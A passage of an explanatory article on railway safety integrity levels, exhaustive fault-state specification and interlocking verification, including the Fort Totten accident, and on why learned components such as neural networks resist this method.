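# Safety integrity levels and exhaustive fault-state specification in railway control, and the problem of learned components

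## How railways specify and prove that a control system is safe

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest, that engineers assign to a safety function of an electronic control system. The grade limits how often the function may fail dangerously and sets how rigorously its makers must develop it. Railways apply SILs to signalling, automatic braking and driverless trains. They also use an older method in which, before a system enters service, its designers list the states it can be in and the faults that can occur, specify a safe reaction to each, and show that the finished system reacts as specified.

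This works well for software that people write rule by rule. Railway companies now also want to use learned components, such as neural networks that recognise obstacles on the track. The behaviour of these components depends on parameters fitted to data, so there are no written rules to check against a list.

### What the control system does

The oldest part of a railway control system is the interlocking, the trackside system that stops signallers or computers from setting signals and points (the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another) in conflicting ways. Automatic train protection (ATP) brakes a train that exceeds its permitted speed or distance. Automated lines add software that drives the trains and software that supervises the timetable. METRO Magazine reports that only the ATP is critical to safety on the Copenhagen Metro. It prevents excess speed, ensures the doors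 have closed before departure, and keeps trains out of occupied sections of track. A mistake in the driving software can make a train late or stop it short of the platform mark, but the ATP still enforces these protections.

The grade of automation (GoA) describes how much of a train's operation is automated. At GoA 0 a driver runs the train on sight. At GoA 1 the driver is supervised by automatic train protection (ATP). At GoA 2 the train runs automatically between stations while a driver in the cab watches the line and can intervene. At GoA 3 there is no driver, but an attendant is on board. At GoA 4, the grade used on the Copenhagen Metro, the train needs no staff on board.

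Railway engineers have an advantage over aircraft designers because a stopped train is usually safe. They can therefore respond to almost any fault by putting the system into a safe state, which generally means setting a signal to stop or braking a train. But a railway with every train stopped is safe only "for a while", according to Abbott Risk Consulting's *Safety Intergrity within Engineering Safety Management* (2022), a guidance note for the international railway industry, because staff then start moving trains under operating rules that protect passengers less well than the failed signalling did. Extra monitoring circuits can also fail and shut down a healthy system. In tunnels, stopping a train can strand passengers underground. Rail Engineer's *Copenhagen challenges for a modern metro* describes a line whose control system generally keeps a train in the station unless the path is clear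 to the next stopping point, in case there is a fire or a failed train ahead.

### Two ways of failing

The European Commission's railway safety regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), defines a hazard as "a condition that could lead to an accident". It defines risk as a combination of how often accidents and incidents cause harm and how severe that harm is. A green signal in front of an occupied section is a hazard, but it leads to an accident only if a train comes along and nobody notices in time.

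Equipment creates hazards when it fails, and it fails in two ways. A random failure happens when hardware wears out or breaks, and engineers can estimate roughly how often a given relay or circuit will do this. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or software, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do, even though nothing has broken. All software failures are systematic.

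The difference matters most when a designer adds a spare. A second relay from a different batch makes a dangerous failure much rarer, because the two relays will seldom break in the same hour. But if two computers run the same faulty program, both will make the same mistake at the same moment, so the second computer doesn't protect against it.

Roger Short, a retired signalling engineer, doubts that random and systematic failures are as distinct as textbooks suggest. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations*, he observes that a component breaks because of heat, voltage and chemistry that would be entirely predictable to anyone who knew the exact circumstances. A software error stays hidden in a rarely used branch of the program until some input reaches it. The operator gets no warning of either. On this view, the practical difference is how well engineers can predict the probability of a failure,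 which determines the defences they use.

### From a tolerable rate to a level

For each hazard, the railway sets a tolerable hazard rate (THR), the highest acceptable frequency of that hazard per hour. The railway sets it because it knows its traffic and is responsible for the overall risk. The supplier then designs a system that meets the THR. SIST's *Railway Applications* (2018), the Slovenian edition of the European standard EN 50126-2, shows this division as an hourglass, with the railway's risk assessment in the upper bulb, the supplier's analysis of causes in the lower bulb, and the list of hazards and safety requirements at the neck. If the supplier discovers a new hazard during design, it refers the hazard back to the railway.

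One hazard usually has several technical causes, so the supplier divides the THR among the functions that could cause the hazard. Each share is a tolerable functional failure rate (TFFR). A table then converts each TFFR into a SIL. The right-hand column below adds the average time between dangerous failures for one unit running continuously.

| SIL | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them, one unit |
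|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 114 years |

A rate of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour means one failure per unit in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. A railway with 1,000 such units should expect one dangerous failure about every 114 years, and a railway with 10,000 should expect one about every 11 years.

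A level crossing shows how the split works. It comes from CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2007), a technical report by the European electrotechnical standards committee, which withdrew it in 2018. The hazard is in effect an unprotected road with a train approaching. The example traces it to causes such as these:

- the crossing starts its warning late or not at all;
- the power supply fails undetected;
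- the roadside warnings fail undetected;
- the controller fails undetected;
- the crossing goes back to its normal position at the wrong time.

Any one of these is enough to expose road users, so their rates add. The example uses five shares of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which give a THR of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one hazard per crossing roughly every 228 years.

The roadside warnings can be split again. They consist of lights and barriers, and road users lose all warning only if both are out of action together. Let the lights fail at a rate λ₁ and stay broken and unnoticed for T₁ hours on average. They are then out of action for a fraction λ₁T₁ of the time, and the barriers likewise for λ₂T₂. The two are down together at a rate of about

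λ₁λ₂(T₁ + T₂).

The example allows the lights and the barriers 7 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour each. If a fault in either goes unnoticed for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, the rate at which both fail together is (7 × 10⁻⁶)² × 2,000, or almost exactly the 10⁻⁷ per hour allowed for the warnings as a whole. The lights and the barriers can therefore each be allowed to fail 70 times as often as the whole warning system.

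This arrangement depends on two conditions. Someone must find faults in time, since doubling the 1,000 hours allowed for finding them doubles the result. The two halves must also be independent in the sense the report defines. If the lights and barriers are functionally independent, the supplier may look up the SIL of each in the table separately, and each becomes a SIL 1 function within a SIL 2 whole. If they are only physically separate, the supplier may still divide the hardware failure rate between them, but the SIL does not change. This is because physical separation protects against breakage but not against a design mistake that both share.

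### Why a SIL prescribes a way of working

The arithmetic so far covers random failures. It cannot cover systematic failures, because nobody can count the mistakes that a team has not yet found. The standards therefore assign a set of working methods to each safety integrity level, on the reasoning that a stricter process leaves fewer mistakes.

According to Abbott Risk Consulting's summary, a supplier at SIL 1 needs basic sound engineering: a quality system, a repeatable and documented development process, thorough checking and testing, a record of decisions and results, and independent assessment. Higher levels require all this with more rigour. Tables in the standards mark techniques as recommended, highly recommended, mandatory or not recommended at each level, and a supplier must justify leaving out a highly recommended one. The standards also separate certain roles so that people don't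 judge their own work.

The guidance gives the example of a train door controller, specified to SIL 4, that releases the doors and controls whether the train may draw power. The supplier has to show, using a fault tree (a diagram that traces a hazard down through the combinations of failures that could cause it), that the hardware's dangerous failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour. There is no such rate for the software. Instead, the supplier selects the techniques that the software standard lists for SIL 4 and provides evidence that competent staff applied them. The analyst may set the probability of software failure to zero in the fault tree, which leaves software out of the calculation but does not mean that it cannot fail.

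A SIL belongs to a function in a particular use, so engineers misuse the term when they speak of a "SIL 4 product". The same equipment may meet its level on one railway and miss it on another with different traffic and maintenance. Even if every part of a system meets SIL 4, the system as a whole may not. EN 50126-2 restricts SILs to electronic functions, so a human driver cannot have one, and a function that only passes on a human command cannot be more dependable than the human.

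The supplier gathers the hazards, calculations and process evidence into a safety case, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases come in layers, of which one may cover a generic product such as an interlocking computer, another a generic application of it, and a third the installation at one station. Each layer relies on the one before and inherits its application conditions, which are the things users must do for the argument to hold, such as testing a part at set intervals. The final claim tends to be modest. Abbott Risk Consulting's model wording states that the requirement was for a given SIL, that the supplier followed the standard's processes for that SIL, and that an independent assessor agreed, but it includes no measured failure rate.

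### The standards

Three European standards govern most of this process. EN 50126 covers the whole life of a railway system, from first concept to disposal, and treats reliability, availability, maintainability and safety together. Its second part contains the methods for deriving safety requirements and SILs. EN 50129 covers safety-related electronic systems for signalling, including their hardware, and sets the structure of the safety case. EN 50716, published as CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), covers software. It replaced EN 50128, which most of the older literature cites, and EN 50657, which covered software on board trains. The Austrian edition, CENELEC's *Bahnanwendungen* (2023), permitted the use of the two older standards until 30 October 2026.

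CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), the new edition of EN 50129 from May 2026, adds requirements on software tools, qualification tests and cybersecurity. National bodies have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards. The Estonian standards body lists the earlier edition, EVS's *Railway applications* (2018), as withdrawn since June 2026, but suppliers can still use it to show conformity with European law until the Official Journal publishes an amendment.

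All three standards derive from IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of programmable electronics. According to the new EN 50129, it forms the railway equivalent of that series together with EN 50126 and EN 50716, so a supplier who complies with the railway set need not also show compliance with IEC 61508. IEC 61508 assumes that a separate protective system monitors a process, such as a chemical reactor, and can shut it down. In that standard, the SIL measures how much risk the protective system removes. Railway signalling seldom works this way, because the equipment that controls the trains usually also protects them. ATP comes closest. Fowler and Graebner have nonetheless outlined how an assessment based on IEC 61508 principles could work for the automatic train control of a hypothetical metro.

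### The common safety method

Alongside the standards, which describe good practice, European Union law sets out when a railway must show that a change is safe. The rule is the common safety method of Regulation 402/2013, which applies to any technical, operational or organisational change. The company making the change, the "proposer", first judges whether it is significant, based on the worst credible consequence, the novelty and complexity of the change, and how easily the company could monitor or reverse it. If the change is significant, the proposer must follow the full procedure, which includes identifying "all reasonably foreseeable hazards", entering them in a hazard record, and showing that the risk from each is acceptable.

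There are three ways to do so, and the proposer chooses among them:

1. Follow a code of practice. If a widely recognised set of rules controls the hazard and the proposer applies it correctly, the risk counts as acceptable without further analysis.
2. Compare with a reference system. The existing system must have a proven record and similar functions, and it must work under similar operating and environmental conditions.
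3. Estimate the risk explicitly, in numbers or in words, and compare it with a criterion.

For the third way, the European Commission set common design targets for electronic systems. If the failure of a function could lead directly (without any other failure) to a catastrophic accident, one that typically affects many people and kills several, the proposer must show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour or less, and then need not reduce the risk further. If the failure could lead directly to an accident that affects very few people but kills at least one, the target is 10⁻⁷ per operating hour. These are the lowest failure rates in the SIL 4 and SIL 2 bands, respectively.

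The targets are the strictest that a member state can require as a condition of recognising another state's approval, unless it sets stricter ones through a formally notified national rule. A proposer may use a weaker target if independent barriers give the same protection, or if the weaker target demonstrably preserves the country's existing level of safety. Like the SIL table, the law pairs a rate with a process. The proposer must also control systematic faults through processes that match the target and come from recognised standards, and must pass the conditions of safe use on to whoever integrates the system. An independent assessment body examines the whole, and the proposer then signs a declaration that all identified hazards are under control.

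### Copenhagen's allocation

The Copenhagen Metro was one of the first driverless railways to go through a process of this kind, while the European standards were still drafts. *Safety Assessment Of Copenhagen Driverless Automatic Mass Transit System* (Wigger and Haspel, 1998) reports that the approval combined those standards with BOStrab, the German regulation for building and operating tramways, and that the inspection company TÜV Rheinland was the assessor. The American firm US&S supplied the train control equipment. According to a report carried by the American rail union BLET, TÜV's assessors found the firm's wayside computer, on-board computer and digital track circuits (which detect trains through the rails) suitable for the project's safety requirements.

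Wigger (2001) later published the SILs in *Experience with safety integrity level (SIL) allocation in railway applications*. According to the summary in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), the interlocking and the control of the speed profile are SIL 4, and the management of the vehicle doors is SIL 3. The levels probably differ because a wrong route or a missed brake application can cause a collision that kills many people, while a door that opens at the wrong moment endangers the few people beside it. The door controller in Abbott Risk Consulting's example had to reach SIL 4, but this does not contradict the SIL 3 rating, because each level comes from a separate analysis of a different train and a different division of the work.

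According to METRO Magazine, Copenhagen's automatic train protection (ATP) must be "guaranteed never to fail". The engineers made a weaker but more exact promise that failures would stay within a tolerable rate. They calculated this rate for the hardware and, for everything else, relied on a development process considered adequate for that rate.

### Does the process deliver the number?

The standing criticism of SILs is that each row of the SIL table joins a rate, which engineers can calculate for hardware, to a set of methods whose effect on the rate of design mistakes nobody has calculated. EN 50126 explicitly leaves systematic failures out of the numerical demonstration. Users still expect a SIL 4 system to fail dangerously no more often than the table states, whatever the cause, and Short considers this reasonable. According to Short, when the standards first appeared, the claim that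 SIL 4 methods would produce SIL 4 failure rates was the opinion of the experts who wrote them. The software standard, EN 50128, adds to the doubt because it prescribed one set of methods for SIL 1 and SIL 2 and another for SIL 3 and SIL 4, although the rates in the table differ tenfold from each level to the next.

Testing cannot practically prove a rate of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, because it would take something like ten billion hours without one. Defenders therefore argue from experience. Abbott Risk Consulting concedes that EN 50128 gives no support for assigning a failure rate to software, but finds using the worst rate in the band "not … unreasonable", because people would have challenged the standard if its methods regularly produced worse software than that. This argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that people notice dangerous failures, and a signal that wrongly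 shows green with no train nearby may leave no trace.

Short tried to replace the argument with a calculation of the accident rate. Manufacturers' data sheets and industry statistics gave about 410 million operating hours for four types of electronic interlocking and 300 million for on-board units of the European Train Control System, 710 million in all. Short knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of such equipment. Because zero accidents would imply a rate of zero, Short assumed one, a common cautious convention, and divided it by the total hours to get 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour.

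The SIL table covers unsafe failures rather than accidents, and most unsafe failures hurt nobody. Short therefore estimated the ratio of failures to accidents from signals passed at danger. Between 1992 and 2001, British drivers passed signals at danger just over 200 times a year in ways that could have caused an accident. Four accidents resulted over the whole period, or about one per 500 events. A ratio between 100 and 1,000 implies an unsafe failure rate of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band even though the equipment was built to SIL 4.

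Short then allowed for what the data had missed by assuming twice as many interlocking hours and, for each interlocking, 25 remote control units and 25 axle counters (devices that detect trains by counting wheels in and out of a section). With those included, the rate falls to about 10⁻⁸, the least demanding end of the SIL 4 range. Short rightly calls this a conjecture, because it rests on assumed equipment numbers and the ratio comes from drivers' errors rather than faulty signals. Both results are cautious, however, because they include an accident that had not happened. The service record is consistent with the belief that the SIL process yields very safe equipment, but it is not yet enough to distinguish true SIL 4 equipment from true SIL 3 equipment, although the table appears to offer that precision.

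### Listing every state and fault

In practice, the design method used alongside the target failure rate has probably done more than the rate itself to keep railway equipment safe. The designer lists every state and every fault, prescribes a reaction to each, and then proves that the design handles everything on the list.

In the train door example, two contacts might monitor each door. Each contact can report "closed", report "open", or report nothing, which gives nine combinations per door. The train may draw power only if both contacts report "closed". If the contacts disagree, the controller withholds power without needing to determine which one is wrong. It also stores a fault code, which identifies the listed fault, is tied to the prescribed reaction, and shows the maintainer where to look. A tester can try all nine combinations in minutes, but a train with twenty doors has 9²⁰ combinations,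 more than 10¹⁹, which is too many to test. Engineers therefore use formal verification, a mathematical proof or exhaustive computer search which shows that a property, here "no power unless every door is closed", holds in every state.

EN 50129 applies the same treatment to hardware. The contents of CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2024), the draft of the current edition, outline something close to a procedure. The designer examines the effects of single faults, shows that supposedly independent items are independent, detects each fault, puts the system into a safe state and keeps it there, and then considers several faults at once. A further annex covers how individual components can fail.

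A proof of this kind shows only that the system handles everything on the list, and the law requires that list to cover only the hazards that a competent team can reasonably foresee. If the system reaches a state that nobody thought of, it will still do something, but the table prescribes no reaction.

A learned component makes this gap much wider. According to the French railway safety authority's *Artificial intelligence* (EPSF, 2023), people write the rules for a programmed component, and it produces the expected result if those rules are complete, correctly coded and correctly executed. For a learned component, people write a general procedure with many adjustable parameters, and a training algorithm sets them using examples, such as thousands of labelled pictures of signals. The computer can then execute every instruction correctly and still mistake a red signal for a green one because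 some parameter has an unsuitable value. Reviewers can't find this error by reading the code, because no line is wrong. Nor can anyone list every possible camera image the component might receive, as they can list nine combinations of door contacts. Two of the three legal routes to acceptance are also hard to use, since a new technique has neither an established code of practice nor a comparable system with a long record. The remaining route is explicit risk estimation, but these failures are systematic, and the railway standards have never quantified failures of that kind.

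## Interlockings: listing every route, state and component failure

An interlocking controls a whole station or junction and has far more states than a pair of door contacts, but its designers use the same method. They list the states of the layout: where the points lie, which sections of track hold trains, and which routes and signals are in use. They also list the ways in which each relay, transistor or cable can fail.

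The method is older than the computer. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) dates the first mechanical interlockings to 1843, relay-based ones to 1929 and computer-based ones to 1978. Some relay interlockings are still in service. In one common design, engineers define every route in advance and write its conditions into a control table, also called an interlocking table. In the other, called "geographical", the interlocking works out routes from the track layout as trains need them. Suppliers of computer interlockings usually write one generic program and load data for each station, so a wrong entry in the table can be as dangerous as a mistake in the program.

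### How an interlocking sets a route

An example is a small junction on a double-track line that runs west to east, with one track for each direction. A branch leaves on the westbound side, so an eastbound train for the branch has to cross the westbound track. A siding joins the westbound track a little further west.

The junction has three points. P1 turns eastbound trains towards the branch, P2 brings trains from the branch onto the westbound track, and P3 does the same for trains from the siding. Each has a normal position, for trains that stay on the main line, and a reverse position. The junction also has six track sections, T1 to T6, and four signals that guard five routes. T3 contains the crossing.

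| Route | Signal | Path | Points normal | Points reverse | Sections clear | Conflicting routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | S1 | Eastbound, main line | P1 | none | T1, T2 | R2 |
| R2 | S1 | Eastbound, to the branch | none | P1 | T1, T3, T4 | R1, R3 |
| R3 | S2 | Westbound, main line | P2, P3 | none | T3, T5, T6 | R2, R4, R5 |
| R4 | S3 | Westbound, from the branch | P3 | P2 | T5, T6 | R3, R5 |
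| R5 | S4 | Westbound, from the siding | none | P3 | T6 | R3, R4 |

The second row means that signal S1 may let a train onto the branch only if P1 lies reverse, sections T1, T3 and T4 are clear, and neither R1 nor R3 is set. R1 conflicts with this route because it needs P1 in the other position, and R3 conflicts because its trains use the same crossing.

Setting R2 takes five steps:

1. **Request.** A signaller or a timetable computer asks for R2.
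2. **Check.** The interlocking compares the request with the row. If R3 is set, or a train is standing on the crossing, nothing happens.
3. **Lock.** A motor drives P1 to reverse, and contacts confirm that it has arrived. The interlocking then locks P1 and rejects any request for R1 or R3.
4. **Clear the signal.** S1 changes to proceed, but only while every condition in the row still holds. If P1 loses contact or a section shows occupied, S1 goes back to stop.
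5. **Release.** S1 returns to stop as the train passes it. Once the train has gone through, the interlocking unlocks P1 and other trains can use the track.

Real tables have more columns. Many also require some clear track beyond the end of the route, in case a driver brakes too late.

### Counting the states

Each point can be normal, reverse, or in neither position because it is moving or its contacts have failed. Three points therefore have 3³ = 27 combinations. Six sections, each clear or occupied, have 2⁶ = 64. Four signals at stop or proceed have 2⁴ = 16, and five routes, set or not set, have 2⁵ = 32. The whole junction has

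27 × 64 × 16 × 32 = 884,736 combinations.

The control table excludes nearly all of them. Only 11 of the 32 combinations of routes avoid a conflict, and each set route fixes some points and restricts when a signal may clear. For example, setting both R1 and R3 fixes all three points. With both signals at stop, the six sections can be in any of their 64 combinations. If only S1 shows proceed, T1 and T2 must be clear, which leaves 16. If only S2 shows proceed, its three sections must be clear, which leaves 8. If both show proceed, only T4 can vary, which leaves 2. This pair of routes therefore has 90 states. Counting the states for all 11 combinations in the same way gives 5,380, about 0.6% of the total.

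The excluded states are still physically possible, since a faulty program could show two green signals at once. Verification has to show that, starting with no routes set and every signal at stop, no sequence of requests and train movements can lead to an excluded state. Failures need separate rules. For example, a point can lose contact under a set route, which violates the table's conditions, and the interlocking must then put the signal back to stop.

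A computer can easily search a junction this small. But every added section doubles the number of states, because each existing state then has two versions. A seventh section raises the count to 1,769,472, and ten extra sections raise it to about 906 million. With 30 extra sections, it reaches about 9.5 × 10¹⁴, which would take a computer 30 years to search at a million states a second. Engineers call this growth state explosion.

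### Covering every state without visiting each one

Model checking is the most common form of automatic verification for interlockings. An engineer gives the tool a model of the system and a property that must always hold. The tool starts from the initial state, works out every state that can follow, then every state that can follow those, and continues until it finds a violation or no new states. If it finds a violation, it prints the sequence of events that led to it. *Safe and Secure Future AI-Driven Railway Technologies* (Seisenberger, ter Beek et al., 2022) calls this "a smart enumeration method". It is smart partly because it handles states in groups. The formula "R2 is set and S1 is at stop" describes many thousands of the junction's combinations, and a tool can calculate what follows from all of them in one operation.

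Inductive proof avoids searching through the states. The tool proves that the property holds at the start and that no single event can take the system from a state where it holds to one where it fails. The property then holds in every state the system can reach, however many there are. The second proof is a logic problem about a single step, which programs called SAT solvers handle well.

A true property can fail this test. Take the property "S1 never shows proceed for the branch while S2 shows proceed", which prevents a collision on the crossing. The solver might return a state in which R2 is set, S1 is still at stop, and S2 shows proceed although R3 is not set. The property holds in that state, but one event later S1 clears and the property fails. The junction can never be in that state, because S2 clears only when R3 is set, but the test does not exclude it.

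Proving an additional fact, such as "a signal shows proceed only while one of its routes is set", rules out the false alarm when combined with the rule against setting R2 and R3 at once. A related technique, k-induction, assumes the property has held for several consecutive steps instead of one, which removes many unreachable starting points. Much of the work therefore goes into finding these additional facts, known as invariants. The Italian rail network company RFI is developing its own interlocking logic, and *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic* (2024) proposes generating the simple invariants from templates and the harder ones with a specialised model checker.

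RFI's project also aims to prove the generic logic once, for any station, whereas earlier attempts tried to check the program as configured for one station. As Seisenberger and colleagues point out, no algorithm can settle such questions for every possible system, so engineers have to simplify the model and guide some of the proof by hand.

### Results on real stations

State explosion soon stopped early projects. Ter Beek and colleagues describe a systematic study of two leading model checkers, NuSMV and SPIN, which could verify interlockings only for small networks. *Verification of railway interlocking* (2016) reports the same problem in Belgium, where the model checker handled a small station but did not finish in reasonable time for larger ones. An earlier article, *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015), describes checking 137 safety properties on an interlocking of realistic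 size, using algorithms the researchers wrote for the purpose. Their model covered a single interlocking, whereas large stations have several that exchange information.

Researchers have found several ways around the problem, and most rely on interlockings being local. Whether R2 and R3 can be set together does not depend on the siding, so a tool can drop P3 from the model before checking that property. In 2016 the Belgian researchers went further and split large stations into components that they could verify separately. With this method, someone must also show that the parts are safe when joined.

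*Verification of Interlocking Systems Using Statistical Model Checking* (2016) replaces exhaustive checking with many random simulations and reports a result with a chosen level of confidence. The method scales well and can also check that no train waits for ever. For safety properties, however, it is closer to very thorough testing than to proof, because it can miss rare events. If 10,000 simulations contain no violation, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 runs in 10,000 would contain one.

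Inductive methods have done most to bring verification into ordinary use. According to ter Beek and colleagues, they allowed the Swedish firm Prover Technology to verify larger stations from the early 2000s. The Paris transport operator RATP tried the firm's tools alongside conventional testing on Métro line 3bis in 2009, and then adopted them for interlockings on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. Alstom has used a rival tool on metro interlockings in Amsterdam, Lusail and Guadalajara. (Proof of the train control software itself, as on Paris Métro Line 14, is a separate technique.)

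British practice was more cautious, at least in 2021. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes SafeCap, a tool that proves safety properties of interlocking data in the form that signalling engineers write. Railways used SafeCap as an advisory check, in addition to manual checking and testing. Its developers were preparing a safety case so that it could replace some of that manual work.

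These tools do find mistakes. Ter Beek and colleagues describe a trial in which Siemens deliberately corrupted a set of configuration data. The engineers expected the tool to find three errors, but it found four. The fourth was a real defect that manual review had missed.

The value of a proof depends on which property the engineer chose to prove. Early projects checked rules of signalling design, for example that two opposing signals never show green together. Tools can derive such rules from the control table, but then any mistakes in the table carry over into the rules. If the junction's designer had forgotten that R2 conflicts with R3, the program would match the table, but two trains could still collide on the crossing. Later projects therefore also used the track layout to check directly for collisions and derailments, which would expose the missing entry.

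Seisenberger and colleagues note that researchers have found bugs in model checkers, and that a tool which finds no violation usually outputs "yes" without evidence. They propose that the tool should also produce a certificate, such as the invariants that make an inductive proof work, which a much simpler program can check. This seems the right approach for a safety case, because an assessor can trust a small program more easily than a large model checker. But the certificate doesn't show whether the model matches the railway, so engineers need the second list to check that.

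### Listing how components fail

The logical model assumes that a section reported as clear really is clear. The hardware has to keep this assumption true even when parts of it break, so designers carry out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). For each component, they list every way it can fail (its failure modes) and trace the effect of each failure on the whole system. They usually combine this analysis with a fault tree.

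EN 50129 contains lists to work from. In the 2018 edition, which the Dutch standards body published as NEN (2018), an annex of 15 tables covers components from resistors and relays to fuses, lamps and batteries. The relay table alone has 25 failure modes. Three of them show how the analysis works for a relay that is energised when a section is clear:

| Failure mode | Effect | What the designer must do |
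|---|---|---|
| The coil breaks | The relay drops and the section shows occupied. Trains stop. | Nothing further, because this is safe |
| The contacts weld together | The section can show clear with a train on it. | Use contact materials that cannot weld, or limit the current, and design the contacts to reduce the risk further |
| The relay does not drop | The section can show clear with a train on it. | Rely on gravity to pull the relay down, with springs if necessary, and build it so that it cannot jam |

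The standard requires SIL 3 and SIL 4 systems to stay safe after any single random hardware fault that engineers recognise as possible. Engineers can achieve this in three ways.

**Inherent fail-safety** uses a single item, such as the relay above, whose credible failures are all harmless. If the designer can justify from physics, construction and test results that a dangerous failure mode is not credible, they may assign that mode a rate of zero in the calculation.

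**Composite fail-safety** uses at least two independent items, which must agree before the system does anything permissive, such as clearing a signal. With two computers, a disagreement stops the trains. With three, the system can act when any two agree (two-out-of-three voting), so trains keep running if one computer breaks.

**Reactive fail-safety** uses a single item with an independent checker that detects a dangerous fault and quickly forces a safe state. A wrong output may get through before the checker acts, so the designer must show that it would be too brief to be dangerous.

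Composite systems, like the level crossing's lights and barriers, depend on fast fault detection. For two identical items that each fail λ times per hour, the earlier formula becomes 2λ²T, where T is the time needed to detect a fault and force a safe state. NEN gives the example of two items that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If T is one hour, the combined rate is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If maintenance staff find the fault only after 1,000 hours, the rate is around 10⁻⁵ per hour, roughly a tenth of the rate for a single item. A two-out-of-three voting system has three possible pairs of computers, so its rate is about three times that of a two-computer system with the same T.

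The lists get less reliable as components become more complicated. The earlier edition, CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2003), had a sixteenth table, for integrated circuits. The 2018 annex drops this table and calls for individual analysis of each chip, because it is hard to predict everything a chip can do when it fails. NEN also warns that the lists "are not necessarily complete". Designers must add any other credible failure mode and report it to the relevant authority, so that later editions can include it.

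### The train that disappeared

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train, and ambulances took 52 others to hospital. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the train control system had stopped detecting the stationary train.

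The line detected trains with track circuits. A transmitter at one end of each section sent a coded audio-frequency signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end, which energised a relay to show that the section was clear. When a train entered, its wheels connected the two rails and diverted the signal, so the relay dropped and the section showed as occupied. The design is fail-safe against the obvious faults. If the power fails or a wire breaks, the signal disappears and the section shows as occupied.

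In this case, a fault created a signal instead of removing one. Transistors in the transmitter's power output produced unwanted pulses, known as parasitic oscillation. The pulses travelled through the metal equipment rack to other modules and reached the receiver without passing through the rails. They occurred only while the transmitter was sending, so they had the same coding as the real signal. The receiver accepted them and kept the relay energised while a train was on the track.

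The stationary train, number 214, had been slowing behind another train when it entered the 225-metre section and the system stopped detecting it. The equipment sent speed commands only to sections it detected as occupied, so train 214 received none. Its controls treated this as a command of zero, and it stopped. Train 112 behind it had also received a command of zero, but at 4:57:20 pm that command changed to 55 miles per hour because the track ahead appeared clear. The trains collided less than a minute later.

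All of this can happen while the control logic works as specified. In the junction example, each of the six sections is either clear or occupied, which gives 64 combinations. But the computer receives only the relays' reports, and each report may be right or wrong. Including that possibility gives each section four conditions and the six sections 4,096 combinations. A proof that covers only the 64 is valid as long as the relays are right. The model omits the dangerous condition, an occupied section reported as clear, because the hardware analysis is supposed to have excluded it.

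The equipment dated from the early 1970s to the late 1980s, so the accident does not test the European standard directly. But the standard's transistor table would have helped only partly, because it lists broken connections, short circuits and changes in amplification, but not oscillation. Elsewhere, the standard tells designers to prevent unwanted coupling between circuits that must be independent, for example by giving them separate power supplies. A designer who followed this requirement might have found the path the pulses took, even without anticipating the pulses.

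The oscillation is also hard to classify as a random failure. Five days before the accident, a crew had replaced the device that fed the signal into the rails and raised the transmitter power from 30% to 55%. In the investigators' tests, the section failed to detect trains at 55% but not at 30% or 60%. A fault that depends on a setting is more like a design mistake than a worn part, and no failure rate for the transistors would have predicted it.

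### What the operator already knew

The failure was foreseeable in 2009. In June 2005, a track circuit near Rosslyn station failed twice in one evening to detect a stationary train. Two drivers saw the train ahead and braked, stopping about 15 metres and 6 metres short by their own estimates. Engineers suspected a short circuit between cables but never established the cause, and they replaced all the components. One engineer kept the old modules in an office, and when investigators tested them in 2009, they found the same kind of oscillation. Stored data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least October 1988, when the records begin.

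The engineers added the failure to their list without knowing its cause. A June 2005 bulletin warned that a circuit could detect trains at its ends but not in the middle, and told staff to test the middle as well by laying a wire across the rails to imitate a train. The operator also wrote a program to search past data for trains that left a section impossibly fast. But the technicians the NTSB interviewed were still following a 1982 procedure that called for one test near the transmitter. The faulty circuit passed that test on 17 June, then missed almost every train until the collision.

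The control room's computer also produced about 3,000 alarms a week for sections that wrongly appeared empty and about 5,000 for sections that wrongly appeared occupied. About 100 of the system's 3,000 track circuits caused most of these alarms. Because there were so many, the operator had classed them as minor, and the computer deleted each one after 60 seconds if nobody responded. If the system lost all trace of a train for 30 seconds, the computer removed it from the display without an alarm.

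The design might have caught the fault by itself if it had considered where trains had been a moment earlier when calculating speed commands. Because it didn't, a train that vanished in the middle of the line looked the same as one that had left. The operator's search program did use trains' earlier positions, but staff ran it on old data, and a manager found no records of the monthly checks that the engineers had recommended.

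After the accident, technicians tested 1,482 track circuits and found this type of oscillation in 82. In eight, it was strong enough that the operator required a correction. The manufacturer's maintenance tests would not have revealed it, according to the NTSB findings reproduced in a railway forum thread, *ntsb hearing on ft totten*. Another finding was that a safety analysis of train control must consider "all foreseeable system failures" that could let trains come too close together. The wording is nearly the same as the European rule on hazards and has the same weakness, because an analyst before 2005 could have met the requirement in good faith and still left this failure out.

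### Why listing works as well as it does

The Fort Totten accident is a serious but unusual counterexample to any claim that the lists are complete. Interlockings suit exhaustive listing for four reasons, and the accident shows where each stops applying.

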